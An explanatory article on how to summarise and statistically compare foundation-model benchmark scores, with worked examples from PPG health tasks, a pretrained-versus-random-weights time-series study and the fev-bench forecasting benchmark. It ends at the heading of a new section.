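# Comparing foundation models across many tasks: win counts, averages and variance across tuning strategies

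## Tasks, tuning and the ways to summarise a table of scores

A foundation model is a neural network that its developers train once on a large, varied dataset and that they or others then adapt to many uses. The first stage, called pretraining, is expensive but seldom needs human labels. For instance, a time series model can learn by filling in hidden stretches of a signal or by predicting how the signal continues. Large language models are the best-known foundation models, and researchers have built others for images, forecasting and medical signals.

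Because a foundation model has to serve many uses, researchers compare models on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks. Each task has one dataset, one target and one measure of error or accuracy, so it gives each model one score. Ten models and fifty tasks produce a table of 500 scores, which researchers have to summarise to say which model is best. There are several common ways to do this, and they can rank the same models differently.

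### Adapting a model to a task

A pretrained network has a backbone that turns an input into features, a list of numbers describing the input. The network has no ready-made output for a task such as detecting an irregular heartbeat, so a researcher attaches a small output layer, often called a head, that maps the features to the required label or value, and then trains on labelled examples. The tuning strategy is the choice of which weights to train and with what settings.

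Kataria, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment*, compared models on photoplethysmography (PPG), the optical pulse signal that smartwatches record. They used the two most common tuning strategies: head-only tuning, which freezes the backbone and trains only the head, and full-model tuning, which trains both. Within each task, every foundation model had the same type of head.

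Head-only tuning tests what the features already contain. When the head is a single linear layer, this is called linear probing, which the survey *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes as a way to check feature quality with little compute. The survey also warns that good results on tidy benchmarks may overstate how well frozen features work on messier clinical data. Full-model tuning tests how good a starting point the pretrained weights are for further training. A model can look unsuited to a task under head-only tuning and still do well under full-model tuning. In tests by Kataria and colleagues, the 120-million-parameter version of Chronos-2, a forecasting model from Amazon, identified which of 35 people a pulse recording came from with 30.61% accuracy under head-only tuning and 87.98% under full-model tuning.

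*AdapterTune* (2026), a method for vision models, takes an intermediate approach. It keeps the backbone frozen but inserts small trainable modules into it, so there is no need to store a full copy of the network for every task. Some forecasting models need no tuning at all. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, is designed to measure how well pretrained models predict series they have never trained on.

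### Five tasks, two models

The table below, with tasks in rows and models in columns, is the smallest that shows the difficulty. The scores are invented and given in per cent correct.

| Task | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 89 | +1 |
| 2 | 71 | 70 | +1 |
| 3 | 61 | 60 | +1 |
| 4 | 81 | 80 | +1 |
| 5 | 50 | 70 | −20 |
| Mean | 70.6 | 73.8 | −3.2 |

Model A can win four tasks out of five while Model B has the higher mean score, and a paper could accurately report either result in its abstract.

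The simplest count is the win score, which is the number of tasks on which a model has the best result, with ties split. A's win score is 4 and B's is 1. The pairwise win rate is the share of tasks on which one model beats a specific other model, with ties counting half, so A's rate against B is 80%. With only two models, the two summaries give the same information. With more than two, they can rank models differently because the win score gives no credit for second place.

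In the PPG benchmark, for example, Kataria and colleagues ran eight foundation models and a pool of traditional machine-learning methods on 23 tasks under full-model tuning. PulsePPG, a model pretrained on pulse recordings, had the highest win score, 8. Among the general time-series models, Moirai-2 won one task and TimesFM won none, yet TimesFM beat Moirai-2 on most tasks when the two are compared directly. It did better on 12 tasks, worse on 8, and tied at the printed precision on 3, a pairwise win rate of 59% if ties count as half. Moirai-2's single win came on blood glucose, where its average error was 34.87 mg/dL against 34.91 for TimesFM. That gap is far smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.45 on each figure, so the win is a very weak reason to prefer Moirai-2.

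To use the pairwise comparisons without printing a grid of them, benchmark designers often report the average win rate, which is a model's pairwise win rate averaged over all the other models. It can be read as the chance that the model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. Average rank is a close relative. On each task the best model gets rank 1, the next rank 2 and so on, and the ranks are then averaged over tasks, which gives A 1.2 and B 1.8. (As Shchur and colleagues show, average rank and average win rate always put the models in the same order.)

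Ranks are popular where the scores have no common unit. The vision benchmark *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) covers problems that need different metrics, some for overlap between image regions and others for pixel error. For each type of problem, it averages each metric over the datasets, ranks the models on that metric, and averages the ranks over metrics. It then averages these ranks over the types of problem. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark of models for neural recordings, ranks models with a step-down procedure that relies on significance tests between pairs of models, so a raw difference in scores is not enough by itself to put one model above another.

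### Averaging scores and averaging ratios

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by the number of tasks, so a point on one task counts as much as a point on any other. This is reasonable for five accuracies in per cent, but not for a table in which heart rate is in beats per minute and sodium in milliequivalents per litre. There, the task with the largest numbers would dominate the mean.

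One way out is to divide. For each task $r$, take the error of model A, $E_{rA}$, over the error of model B, $E_{rB}$. The units cancel, and the ratios can go into a geometric mean, the $R$-th root of the product of $R$ numbers:

$$G_{AB} = \left(\prod_{r=1}^{R} \frac{E_{rA}}{E_{rB}}\right)^{1/R}$$

In the example the error is 100 minus the score, so the ratios are 10/11, 29/30, 39/40, 19/20 and 50/30. Their product is 1.357 and its fifth root is 1.063. A's errors are about 6% larger than B's by this measure, which agrees with the arithmetic mean in favouring B. (With a fixed baseline model in the denominator, one minus this quantity is the skill score that some forecasting benchmarks report.)

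The arithmetic mean of the ratios can make each of two models look worse than the other. Suppose A has half of B's error on one task and twice B's error on another. The arithmetic mean of ½ and 2 is 1.25, so A looks 25% worse than B. Dividing B's errors by A's instead gives 2 and ½, which also average 1.25, so B looks 25% worse than A. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026), which deals with measurements of computer speed, points out that the choice of baseline can alter the ranking under arithmetic or harmonic means, but not under the geometric mean. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) calls the arithmetic averaging of normalised quantities a surprisingly common error, and compares it to a shopkeeper pricing two discounted items by averaging the discounts.

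*Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (2018) notes that the geometric mean breaks down if any error is exactly zero. In the measure's favour, the review adds that if two methods have geometric mean errors of 10 and 12, the second method's errors are 20% higher. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* says that in general the geometric mean has no simple interpretation. For comparing two models, I mostly agree with the review, because a typical ratio is easy to understand.

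The weight that ratios give to easy tasks needs more care. Suppose the scores on task 1 in the example were changed to 99 for model A and 98 for model B. The gap is still one point, and B still leads by 3.2 points on the arithmetic mean (75.6 against 72.4). But A's error on that task is now half of B's (1 against 2), and the geometric mean of the ratios falls from 1.063 to 0.943. By this measure, A's errors are now about 6% smaller than B's. A one-point difference near the ceiling is enough to reverse the ranking because halving an error of 2 counts as much as halving an error of 40.

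For the original five tasks the summaries come out as follows.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win score | 4 | 1 | On how many tasks is this the best model in the table? |
| Pairwise win rate | 80% | 20% | How often does it beat one particular rival? |
| Average win rate | 80% | 20% | How often does it beat a rival picked at random? |
| Average rank | 1.2 | 1.8 | What place does it take on average? |
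| Arithmetic mean | 70.6 | 73.8 | How many points does it score per task? |
| Geometric mean of error ratios | 1.063 | 0.941 | How large are its errors as a multiple of the rival's? |

The first four rows favour A and the last two favour B. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, describe this divide as one between ordinal and cardinal summaries. An ordinal summary uses only which model beats which on each task, while a cardinal one also uses the size of the differences. Their terms come from voting theory, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) traces this analogy through more than a decade of work on benchmarks.

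Whether the size of the differences in score should count depends on whether a bad result on one task can be made up for on another. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) raises this question about benchmarks in general. Someone who must run a single model on all five tasks, and values every point equally, should choose B. Someone whose own problem resembles tasks 1 to 4 should choose A, though its advantage there is only a single point. Task 5 is also worth checking separately, because A's 20-point deficit might reflect a real weakness or a failed training run.

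### What could have made the scores different

Each number in the table depends on at least five factors, some chosen and some random: the test sample, the seed, the tuning strategy, the model size and the choice of tasks.

A test set is a sample, and another sample of equal quality would have given a somewhat different score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. Even if each model always answers a given question the same way, the sampling of questions alone gives the number correct a standard deviation of about 5, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that the second model is better.

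The seed is a number that sets the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights of the head and the order of the training data. Training again with a new seed gives a new score on the same test set. Averaging over several seeds reduces this variation but not the uncertainty from the test sample, because every run is scored on the same questions. An error bar from five seeds can therefore be very short and still omit most of the uncertainty.

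The tuning strategy can change which model wins. Kataria and colleagues compared four model families on six PPG classification tasks. When they tuned only the head, GPT-PPG, a specialist pulse model, won both atrial fibrillation detection tasks, and MOMENT, a generalist model, won the other four. When they tuned the full model, MOMENT won three tasks, Chronos-2 won two, MOMENT-PPG (the MOMENT design pretrained on pulse data) won one, and GPT-PPG won none.

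Larger models did not reliably perform better. In the three families with three sizes, the largest version gave the best result under full-model tuning in 5 of 18 combinations of family and task, while picking a size at random would be expected to find the best one in 6. The number of sizes also affects the win counts. Kataria and colleagues added up the wins of all sizes within a family, so Chronos-2, which was tested in only two sizes while each of the others was tested in three, had fewer chances to win.

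Which model wins also depends on the mix of classification and regression tasks in the benchmark. Under full-model tuning, MOMENT had the highest win score on the six classification tasks. On 45 regression tasks from the same study, MOMENT-PPG led with 15.5 wins, followed by Chronos-2 with 14.25 and MOMENT with 8.

Papers do not always separate these sources, and the word "variance" often covers several of them. In the PPG study, it covers the spread of a family's results across tasks, model sizes and tuning strategies. The standard deviation on classification is 15.25% of the mean for MOMENT and 20.24% for Chronos-2. The calculation does not include variation between seeds, so MOMENT's lower figure does not show that its results are steadier from one training run to the next. Much of the spread may reflect that some tasks are harder than others. Chronos-2's improvement from 30.61% to 87.98%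 on identifying people also contributes to its higher variance, although it is a benefit for anyone who plans to tune the full model.

### Standard deviations, intervals and pairing

A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a set of numbers from their mean. A standard error is the standard deviation that a summary, such as a mean, would have across many repetitions of the whole study. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 such repetitions. All three depend on whether the seed, the test sample or the tasks change between repetitions.

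Pairing makes small differences between models easier to see. A paired comparison first subtracts B's score from A's on each task, which removes the difficulty that the two models share. On tasks 1 to 4 of the example, A's scores run from 61 to 90, with a standard deviation of about 12.5 points, because some tasks are harder than others for both models. The one-point difference between the two means is small compared with that spread, but the paired differences are +1, +1, +1 and +1, with no spread.

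Wang explains the idea with exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's paper and another scored 60% on last year's, the second may just have had easier questions. The same gap is stronger evidence that the second student is better if both sat the same paper. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two language models at around 50% accuracy must differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to reach the usual threshold of significance. Pairing by problem lowers that to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same reasoning applies to tasks within a benchmark as to questions within a test. Pairing helps more when the two models' scores rise and fall together more closely. Across all five tasks in the example, the standard error of the difference in means is 8.6 points without pairing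 and 4.2 with it, and B's lead of 3.2 is smaller than either.

Bootstrapping over tasks shows how much a summary depends on the list of tasks. Each round draws five tasks at random from the five in the table, with replacement, so some tasks can appear more than once and others not at all. It then computes the summary on the new list. After many rounds, the range that holds the middle 95% of the results serves as a confidence interval. Each draw takes a whole row, with both models' scores, so the comparison stays paired. Shchur and colleagues do this 1,000 times with the 100 tasks of fev-bench.

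With five tasks, we can calculate the result exactly, because it depends only on how often task 5 is drawn. A has the higher mean, by one point, in the 33% of redrawn lists that omit task 5, and B has the higher mean in the other 67%. The 95% interval for A's mean minus B's runs from −11.6 to +1. A wins a majority of tasks in 94% of the redrawn lists, but the 95% interval for its pairwise win rate runs from 40% to 100%, which includes an even split. Neither of the two seemingly contradictory headlines, "A wins four of five" and "B has the higher mean", has enough support to rule out that the models are equal.

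Such an interval is useful only for generalising beyond the listed tasks. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which has wider intervals. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. Generalising beyond a whole benchmark requires its tasks to resemble independent draws from the tasks people care about, and they often do not. Six of the 23 tasks in the PPG benchmark, for example, are blood-pressure tasks from three datasets, each of which supplies one task for the upper reading and one for the lower. A bootstrap that treats those six as unrelated will tend to give intervals that are too narrow. Resampling also cannot add kinds of task that the benchmark left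 out.

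## Pretrained against random weights in time-series classification

Paired comparisons can also measure how much of a foundation model's performance comes from its pretraining. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim, 2026) compared seven pretrained models with copies that had random weights. The copies used the same architecture, data processing and types of classifier, so the comparison isolates the effect of the pretrained weights.

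A network with random weights can do surprisingly well, because a classifier can often find useful combinations even among random features. For example, ROCKET, an established method for classifying time series, passes each signal through random filters and trains a classifier on the results.

The tasks came from the UEA archive, a public collection of 30 classification datasets in which each recording has several channels. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim froze every backbone, so their results apply to head-only tuning. They trained two linear classifiers (ridge and logistic regression) and two nonlinear ones (a support vector machine and a random forest) on the features. They used five seeds for the copies with random weights. They then averaged over seeds and classifiers, which gave each model two scores per dataset, one with pretrained weights and one with random weights. Some runs did not finish,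 which left 26 datasets for six of the models and 27 for UniTS, a total of 183 pairs of scores.

| Model | Mean gain from pretraining (points) | 95% interval | Median gain | Wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENT-Small | 2.29 | −1.20 to 5.46 | 2.40 | 21 / 1 / 4 |
| MOMENT-Base | 1.43 | −2.02 to 4.67 | 1.20 | 17 / 0 / 9 |
| MOMENT-Large | 1.76 | −1.73 to 4.82 | 2.35 | 16 / 0 / 10 |
| Mantis | 2.56 | −0.29 to 5.45 | 2.60 | 18 / 1 / 7 |
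| MantisV2 | 2.58 | 0.16 to 5.08 | 0.80 | 16 / 0 / 10 |
| UniTS | 2.24 | 0.80 to 3.83 | 0.40 | 18 / 1 / 8 |
| NuTime | 5.19 | 2.80 to 7.85 | 4.20 | 21 / 0 / 5 |

Pretrained weights beat random weights in 127 of the 183 comparisons, tied in 3 and lost in 53, with a mean gain of 2.58 percentage points. The gain was similar for linear classifiers (2.33 points) and nonlinear ones (2.83), though individual models varied more. Mantis, for example, gained 0.38 points with ridge regression and 4.71 with the support vector machine. The larger versions of MOMENT gained no more from pretraining than the smallest.

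### Counting wins with the sign test

The statistical tests in this study became common in machine learning after Demšar recommended them in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006). Demšar reviewed five years of papers from a leading conference and found that between a quarter and a half of the relevant ones used some procedure to compare methods overall. The only common significance test was the t-test, which uses the average difference between methods. Demšar objected that score differences on different datasets may not be comparable and that a few extreme datasets can distort the average.

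The sign test avoids both problems by using only the number of wins and losses. If pretraining made no difference, the random weights would be as likely to win on each dataset as the pretrained ones. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

MOMENT-Small had 21 wins, 1 tie and 4 losses. Demšar's rule is to split ties evenly and ignore one if their number is odd, which leaves 25 datasets here. The chance of 21 or more heads in 25 tosses, doubled to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, is

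$$p = 2 \times \frac{1}{2^{25}}\sum_{k=21}^{25}\binom{25}{k} = 2 \times \frac{15{,}276}{33{,}554{,}432} \approx 0.0009$$

(own calculation). By this test there is strong evidence that pretraining helps MOMENT-Small on more than half of datasets like these.

Some researchers count only the wins that are statistically significant on an individual dataset. Demšar shows why this is a mistake with a hypothetical method that beats its rival on all 1,000 datasets, each time by an insignificant margin. Luck could explain any one of those wins, but hardly all of them.

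### Ranking the differences with the Wilcoxon test

The sign test treats a gain of 0.1 points and a loss of 20 points as equally important. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Demšar preferred for comparing two methods, takes some account of size. It has four steps:

1. Subtract the random score from the pretrained score on each dataset.
2. Put the differences in order of size, ignoring their signs, and give the smallest rank 1.
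3. Add up the ranks of the gains and, separately, the ranks of the losses.
4. Find how often chance alone would make the two sums at least this unequal, if the differences were symmetric around zero.

Without the tied dataset, the ranks for MOMENT-Small run from 1 to 25. These are the five largest differences, the two smaller losses and the smallest gain.

| Dataset | Random (%) | Pretrained (%) | Difference | Rank |
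|---|---|---|---|---|
| HandMovementDirection | 48.8 | 27.0 | −21.8 | 25 |
| EigenWorms | 52.5 | 74.0 | +21.5 | 24 |
| AtrialFibrillation | 31.0 | 11.7 | −19.3 | 23 |
| DuckDuckGeese | 26.6 | 45.5 | +18.9 | 22 |
| RacketSports | 70.5 | 79.4 | +8.9 | 21 |
| SelfRegulationSCP2 | 54.9 | 48.9 | −6.0 | 17 |
| PenDigits | 97.2 | 95.3 | −1.9 | 7 |
| MotorImagery | 50.4 | 50.5 | +0.1 | 1 |

The ranks of the four losses add up to 72 and those of the 21 gains to 253 (own calculation), where an even split would be 162.5 each. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim report a p-value of 0.011. (The rounded scores in their tables give 0.012 to 0.015, depending on how one treats the tie.)

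The Wilcoxon p-value is about twelve times the sign test's, although the Wilcoxon test is usually more sensitive. It is higher here because the Wilcoxon test ranks differences by size, and two of the four losses are among the three largest. Those two losses contribute 48 of the 72 points on the losing side, whereas the sign test counts them as 2 of 25 datasets.

The bootstrap interval for the mean gain, computed by resampling datasets, uses the full size of each difference. MOMENT-Small's gains total 108 points and its losses total 49, with HandMovementDirection and AtrialFibrillation accounting for 41 points of the losses. Bootstrap samples that include these two datasets several times can have a negative mean, so the interval runs from −1.20 to 5.46 and includes zero. A paired t-test of the mean gives a p-value of about 0.20 (own calculation).

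These results are compatible because they measure different things. Pretraining helps MOMENT-Small on most datasets, usually by a few points, but occasionally does a lot of harm. With only 26 datasets, we can't tell whether the average effect is positive. MantisV2 has the opposite pattern. The interval for its mean gain lies just above zero, but with 16 wins and 10 losses, its Wilcoxon p-value is 0.116. A few large gains raise its mean to 2.58 points, while its median gain is 0.80.

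### Correcting for seven tests

With a threshold of 0.05, a single test of a model that gains nothing from pretraining has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With seven independent tests of such models, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^7$, or about 30%. Holm's correction reduces this to at most 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted p-value is smaller than the one before it, the correction raises it to match, so once one result misses the threshold, all later results do too.

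The table shows the correction for the seven Wilcoxon tests, with uncorrected sign-test p-values (own calculations) in the last column.

| Model | Wilcoxon p | Multiply by | Holm-adjusted p | Sign-test p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuTime | < 0.001 | 7 | 0.002 | 0.0025 |
| MOMENT-Small | 0.011 | 6 | 0.066 | 0.0009 |
| UniTS | 0.021 | 5 | 0.107 | 0.076 |
| Mantis | 0.053 | 4 | 0.210 | 0.043 |
| MOMENT-Large | 0.075 | 3 | 0.225 | 0.33 |
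| MantisV2 | 0.116 | 2 | 0.233 | 0.33 |
| MOMENT-Base | 0.143 | 1 | 0.233 | 0.17 |

Three of the Wilcoxon p-values are below 0.05 before Holm's correction, but only NuTime's is afterwards. With sign tests, both MOMENT-Small and NuTime would be significant, with adjusted p-values of 0.006 and 0.015. Researchers therefore have to choose the test before they see the results. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim made the conventional choice, using the Wilcoxon test with Holm's correction as their primary analysis.

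MOMENT-Small's result is also fragile. On AtrialFibrillation, the accuracies of the individual pretrained classifiers are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests a test set of 15 recordings. The loss of 19.3 points there amounts to about three recordings. Without that dataset, MOMENT-Small's Wilcoxon p-value would be about 0.004 (own calculation), which would pass Holm's correction whatever the other six results were. It would be wrong to drop the dataset after seeing the scores, but a verdict that depends on three recordings is weak evidence either way. Demšar's tests assume that each score is a reliable estimate of performance on its dataset, which a test set this small can hardly provide.

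Holm's correction does not require the tests to be independent. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of models for tabular data, points out that this matters whenever every comparison uses the same datasets. The correction also does not always remove most of the findings. *Beyond IID* compared 27 methods on 142 datasets, and 260 of the 351 pairs still differed significantly after correction. The random-weights study has fewer than a fifth as many datasets, and its differences are mostly small.

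### Why 183 pairs are not 183 pieces of evidence

Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim also ran one Wilcoxon test on all 183 pairs, which gave a p-value below 0.001. They treat this result as secondary because the same datasets recur across models.

Counting MOMENT-Small's results seven times would turn its 21 wins and 4 losses into 147 wins and 28 losses, and the p-value would fall to almost nothing without any new data. The real models are not copies of each other, but their results are clearly related. On HandMovementDirection, pretraining lowered scores by 21.8, 25.2 and 21.8 points for the three sizes of MOMENT, 10.9 for Mantis and 7.3 for MantisV2. On EigenWorms, it raised scores for the three sizes of MOMENT by 21.5, 18.2 and 17.3 points. The 183 pairs come from just 28 datasets, and much of what a second or third model adds on a dataset repeats what the first one showed.

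A simple remedy is to average the gain over the seven models first, so that each dataset counts once. On the 24 datasets that all seven models completed, the average gain is positive on 19 and negative on 5, with a mean of 2.6 points (own calculation). The sign test then gives a p-value of 0.007 and the Wilcoxon test 0.009. A sign test on the pooled 127 wins and 53 losses would give a p-value below one in ten million. The evidence that pretraining helps these seven models on average is good, but much weaker than the pooled p-value suggests.

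### Ten methods on 24 datasets

A foundation model that gains from pretraining is not necessarily the best method for the task, so Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim compared the seven pretrained models with three methods that need no pretraining. ROCKET and Hydra use convolutional filters, and Quant uses quantiles of the signal over intervals. They gave every tied method a full win, so their win counts add up to 36. The last column instead divides each tied win among the tied methods (own calculation).

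| Method | Mean accuracy | Average rank | Wins | Win score, ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | 0.754 | 3.48 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Hydra | 0.752 | 3.58 | 10 | 7.6 |
| Quant | 0.752 | 4.25 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Mantis | 0.731 | 3.94 | 6 | 4.4 |
| MantisV2 | 0.720 | 4.77 | 4 | 1.6 |
| MOMENT-Small | 0.703 | 5.73 | 3 | 1.4 |
| MOMENT-Large | 0.700 | 6.38 | 0 | 0 |
| MOMENT-Base | 0.698 | 6.67 | 1 | 0.1 |
| NuTime | 0.653 | 7.69 | 0 | 0 |
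| UniTS | 0.650 | 8.52 | 1 | 1.0 |

ROCKET has the highest mean accuracy and the best average rank, while Hydra has the most wins. MOMENT-Base's only win is a tie on BasicMotions, where all seven methods classified every recording correctly. NuTime's version with random weights was so weak that NuTime is second from last here despite gaining the most from pretraining.

Mantis has a better average rank than Quant, but its mean accuracy is 2.1 points lower. Mantis wins on 12 datasets, loses on 10 and ties on 2 (own calculation), but its losses are by much larger margins than its wins. Quant leads by 39.5 points on EthanolConcentration and by 22.0 on HandMovementDirection. Without these two datasets, Mantis's mean would be about half a point higher than Quant's.

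The protocol may also put the foundation models at a disadvantage. Their scores are averages over four classifiers, including any that work poorly with their features, while ROCKET, Hydra and Quant each use their own classifier. On EthanolConcentration, for instance, NuTime reached 60.1% with logistic regression and 26.2% with a random forest, but its score in the comparison is the average, 43.8%. A NuTime user would try to pick the best classifier using the training data.

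### Critical difference diagrams

For more than two methods, Demšar recommended starting with the Friedman test, which checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, the Nemenyi test looks for the pairs responsible. It calls two methods significantly different if their average ranks are at least a critical difference apart:

$$CD = q_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

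Here $k$ is the number of methods, $N$ is the number of datasets, and $q_\alpha$ is a constant that grows with $k$ to account for the number of pairs compared. Demšar also introduced the critical difference diagram, which places the methods along a line by average rank and uses bars to connect methods that do not differ significantly.

Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim did not test the differences among the ten methods, but their average ranks are enough for a test. The Friedman statistic is about 75, above the 16.9 needed for significance. For ten methods $q_{0.05}$ is 3.164, so with 24 datasets the critical difference is 2.77 (own calculations). ROCKET is significantly better than MOMENT-Large, MOMENT-Base, NuTime and UniTS. In a critical difference diagram, one bar would run from ROCKET to MOMENT-Small and another from MOMENT-Small to NuTime.

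There are too few data to say whether MOMENT-Small belongs with ROCKET or with NuTime. It cannot be equal to both, since ROCKET is significantly better than NuTime. Demšar discusses a similar case and calls it "statistical nonsense" to place a method in two groups at once.

### Objections to average-rank tests

A method's rank on a dataset depends on all the other methods in the table. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) shows that this can make two equally good methods appear significantly different. In its example, A scores 50 and B scores 80 on ten datasets, and the scores are reversed on another ten. A direct comparison gives a p-value of 1. The paper then adds three methods that rank between A and B on the first ten datasets. On the other ten, two of the three beat both A and B, and the third loses to both. The average ranks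 of A and B now differ by 1.5, which exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, so the test declares B significantly different from A.

Adding other methods to a comparison can also hide a real difference between two methods. In a simulation with 20 datasets, the sign test detected that B was better than A 94% of the time. When three much stronger methods were added, the average-rank test detected it less than 5% of the time, because the critical difference grew with the number of methods while the gap in rank between A and B stayed the same.

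Benavoli, Corani and Mangili recommend testing each pair of methods with a sign test or a Wilcoxon test, which uses only those two methods' scores, and then correcting for the number of pairs. Time-series researchers have largely followed this advice. In *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks*, Henderson and Fulcher (2026) report that average ranks still set the positions in a critical difference diagram, but Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction determine the bars. They object that ranks impose a false hierarchy on methods that perform about equally. When they used a method that accounts for the size of differences to compare nine sets of time-series features, 85.3% of the pairwise comparisons were ties.

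Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, argue that the Holm correction brings the original problem back, because it makes the Wilcoxon p-value for two methods depend on which other methods are in the comparison. They took four classifiers and added different sets of four more from a pool of published results. The original four had the same scores each time, but the pattern of significant differences among them came out four different ways. A researcher who wants to claim that a new method is "not significantly worse" than the best existing one could add more methods to the comparison.

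The random-weights study has the same weakness. If Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim had left out MOMENT-Base and MOMENT-Large, they would have multiplied MOMENT-Small's p-value of 0.011 by four instead of six. The result, 0.044, would have counted as significant (own calculation).

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose replacing the diagram with a grid that shows the mean difference between each pair of methods, the number of wins, ties and losses, and the uncorrected p-value. They treat the p-value as a description of how far apart two methods are on the benchmark, not as a prediction about new data, because researchers often develop their methods on the same datasets. In their example, the neural network H-InceptionTime leads another, InceptionTime, by an average of 0.33 points across 108 datasets, with 51 wins, 21 ties and 36 losses, and a p-value of 0.049. The difference is not significant after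 Holm's correction for the five methods in the example.

The grid is the better way to present results, since it shows how large and how consistent a difference is. Dropping the correction is harder to justify. Someone who chose MOMENT-Small before seeing any results could reasonably use its uncorrected p-value, but someone who reports the most impressive of seven models has to correct for having compared all seven. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim publish both p-values, so readers can use whichever fits their case.

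### No significant difference does not mean no difference

Six of the seven models have no significant gain from pretraining after Holm's correction. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim warn against concluding that pretraining does nothing for these models. A high p-value can mean that the true difference is close to zero, or that there are too few datasets to detect a difference that matters.

In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani, Demšar and colleagues (2016) make this one of their main arguments for giving up significance tests. They point out that a p-value is not the probability that two methods are equal, and that no two methods have exactly the same accuracy. They suggest choosing a range of differences too small to matter, such as one percentage point either way for classifiers, and using Bayesian methods to calculate the probability that the true difference lies in that range. Two methods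 count as practically equivalent if that probability is above 95%.

They tried this on 540 comparisons, each between two classifiers on a single dataset. A t-test found no significant difference in 341 of them, but the Bayesian analysis found the classifiers practically equivalent in only 74 of those. In the other 267, the data were too weak for a conclusion. In 6 other comparisons, the t-test found a significant difference but the Bayesian analysis found practical equivalence.

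The intervals for the mean gain allow a rough version of the same check on the pretrained models. None of the seven intervals lies entirely within one point of zero, so the study does not show for any model that pretrained and random weights are practically equivalent. Only NuTime's interval, from 2.80 to 7.85, lies entirely above one point. For the other six models, the average gain could be large enough to matter or too small to matter, and for four of them it could be a loss. Narrowing MOMENT-Small's interval to one point on either side of its mean would take about 300 datasets with a similar spread of results (own calculation), ten times as many as the archive contains.

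## Win rates and skill scores in fev-bench

The random-weights study had fewer than 30 datasets, too few to settle most of its comparisons. Forecasting benchmarks are larger, and fev-bench has 100 tasks. Shchur and colleagues, who built it at Amazon, publish an average win rate and a skill score for every model. They bootstrap over the tasks to show which differences between models depend on the selection of tasks.

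### Tasks, models and error measures

In a forecasting task, a model receives a series up to a cutoff date and predicts a fixed number of future values. In an electricity price task, for example, it predicts prices for the next 24 hours. Most tasks repeat this at several cutoff dates, up to 20, and average the errors. The tasks use 96 datasets: 26 on energy, 20 each on cloud computing and retail, 10 on economics, 8 on health, 7 on mobility and 5 on nature. In 46 tasks, the model can also use covariates, other data that may help with the forecast, such as planned promotions or the weather.

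Shchur and colleagues ran 21 models. Nine are pretrained and forecast each series without tuning. Five are machine-learning models trained on each task's own data, four are statistical methods, and three are simple rules. One of the rules, Seasonal Naive, repeats the value from one season earlier, so its forecast for this December is last December's figure. Seasonal Naive is the fixed baseline for the skill score.

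The benchmark has two main error measures. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) applies to forecasts that give a single number for each future date. For one series with $H$ future values after time $T$, it is

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H}\frac{|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{a}$$

where $y_t$ is the actual value, $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast, and $a$ is the average absolute change from one season to the next in the series' past. If a shop's monthly sales usually differ by 20 units from the same month a year earlier, and the forecasts miss by 10 units on average, the MASE is 0.5. Tasks with several series average this figure over all of them.

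The scaled quantile loss (SQL) applies to forecasts that also express uncertainty. The model gives nine numbers for each date, from a 10% quantile, which the outcome should fall below one time in ten, to a 90% quantile. The loss for a forecast $\hat{y}$ at level $q$ is

$$\rho_q = \begin{cases} 2q\,(y-\hat{y}) & \text{if the outcome is above the forecast}\\ 2(1-q)(\hat{y}-y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

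If the 90% quantile forecast is 100 units, an outcome of 110 gives a loss of 18 and an outcome of 90 gives a loss of 2. A model therefore does best by forecasting a number that the outcome exceeds only 10% of the time. SQL combines the losses at all nine levels and divides by the same $a$ as MASE. The loss at the 50% level is the absolute error, so MASE covers only the middle forecast. The results below use SQL unless they mention MASE.

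### From errors to win rates and skill scores

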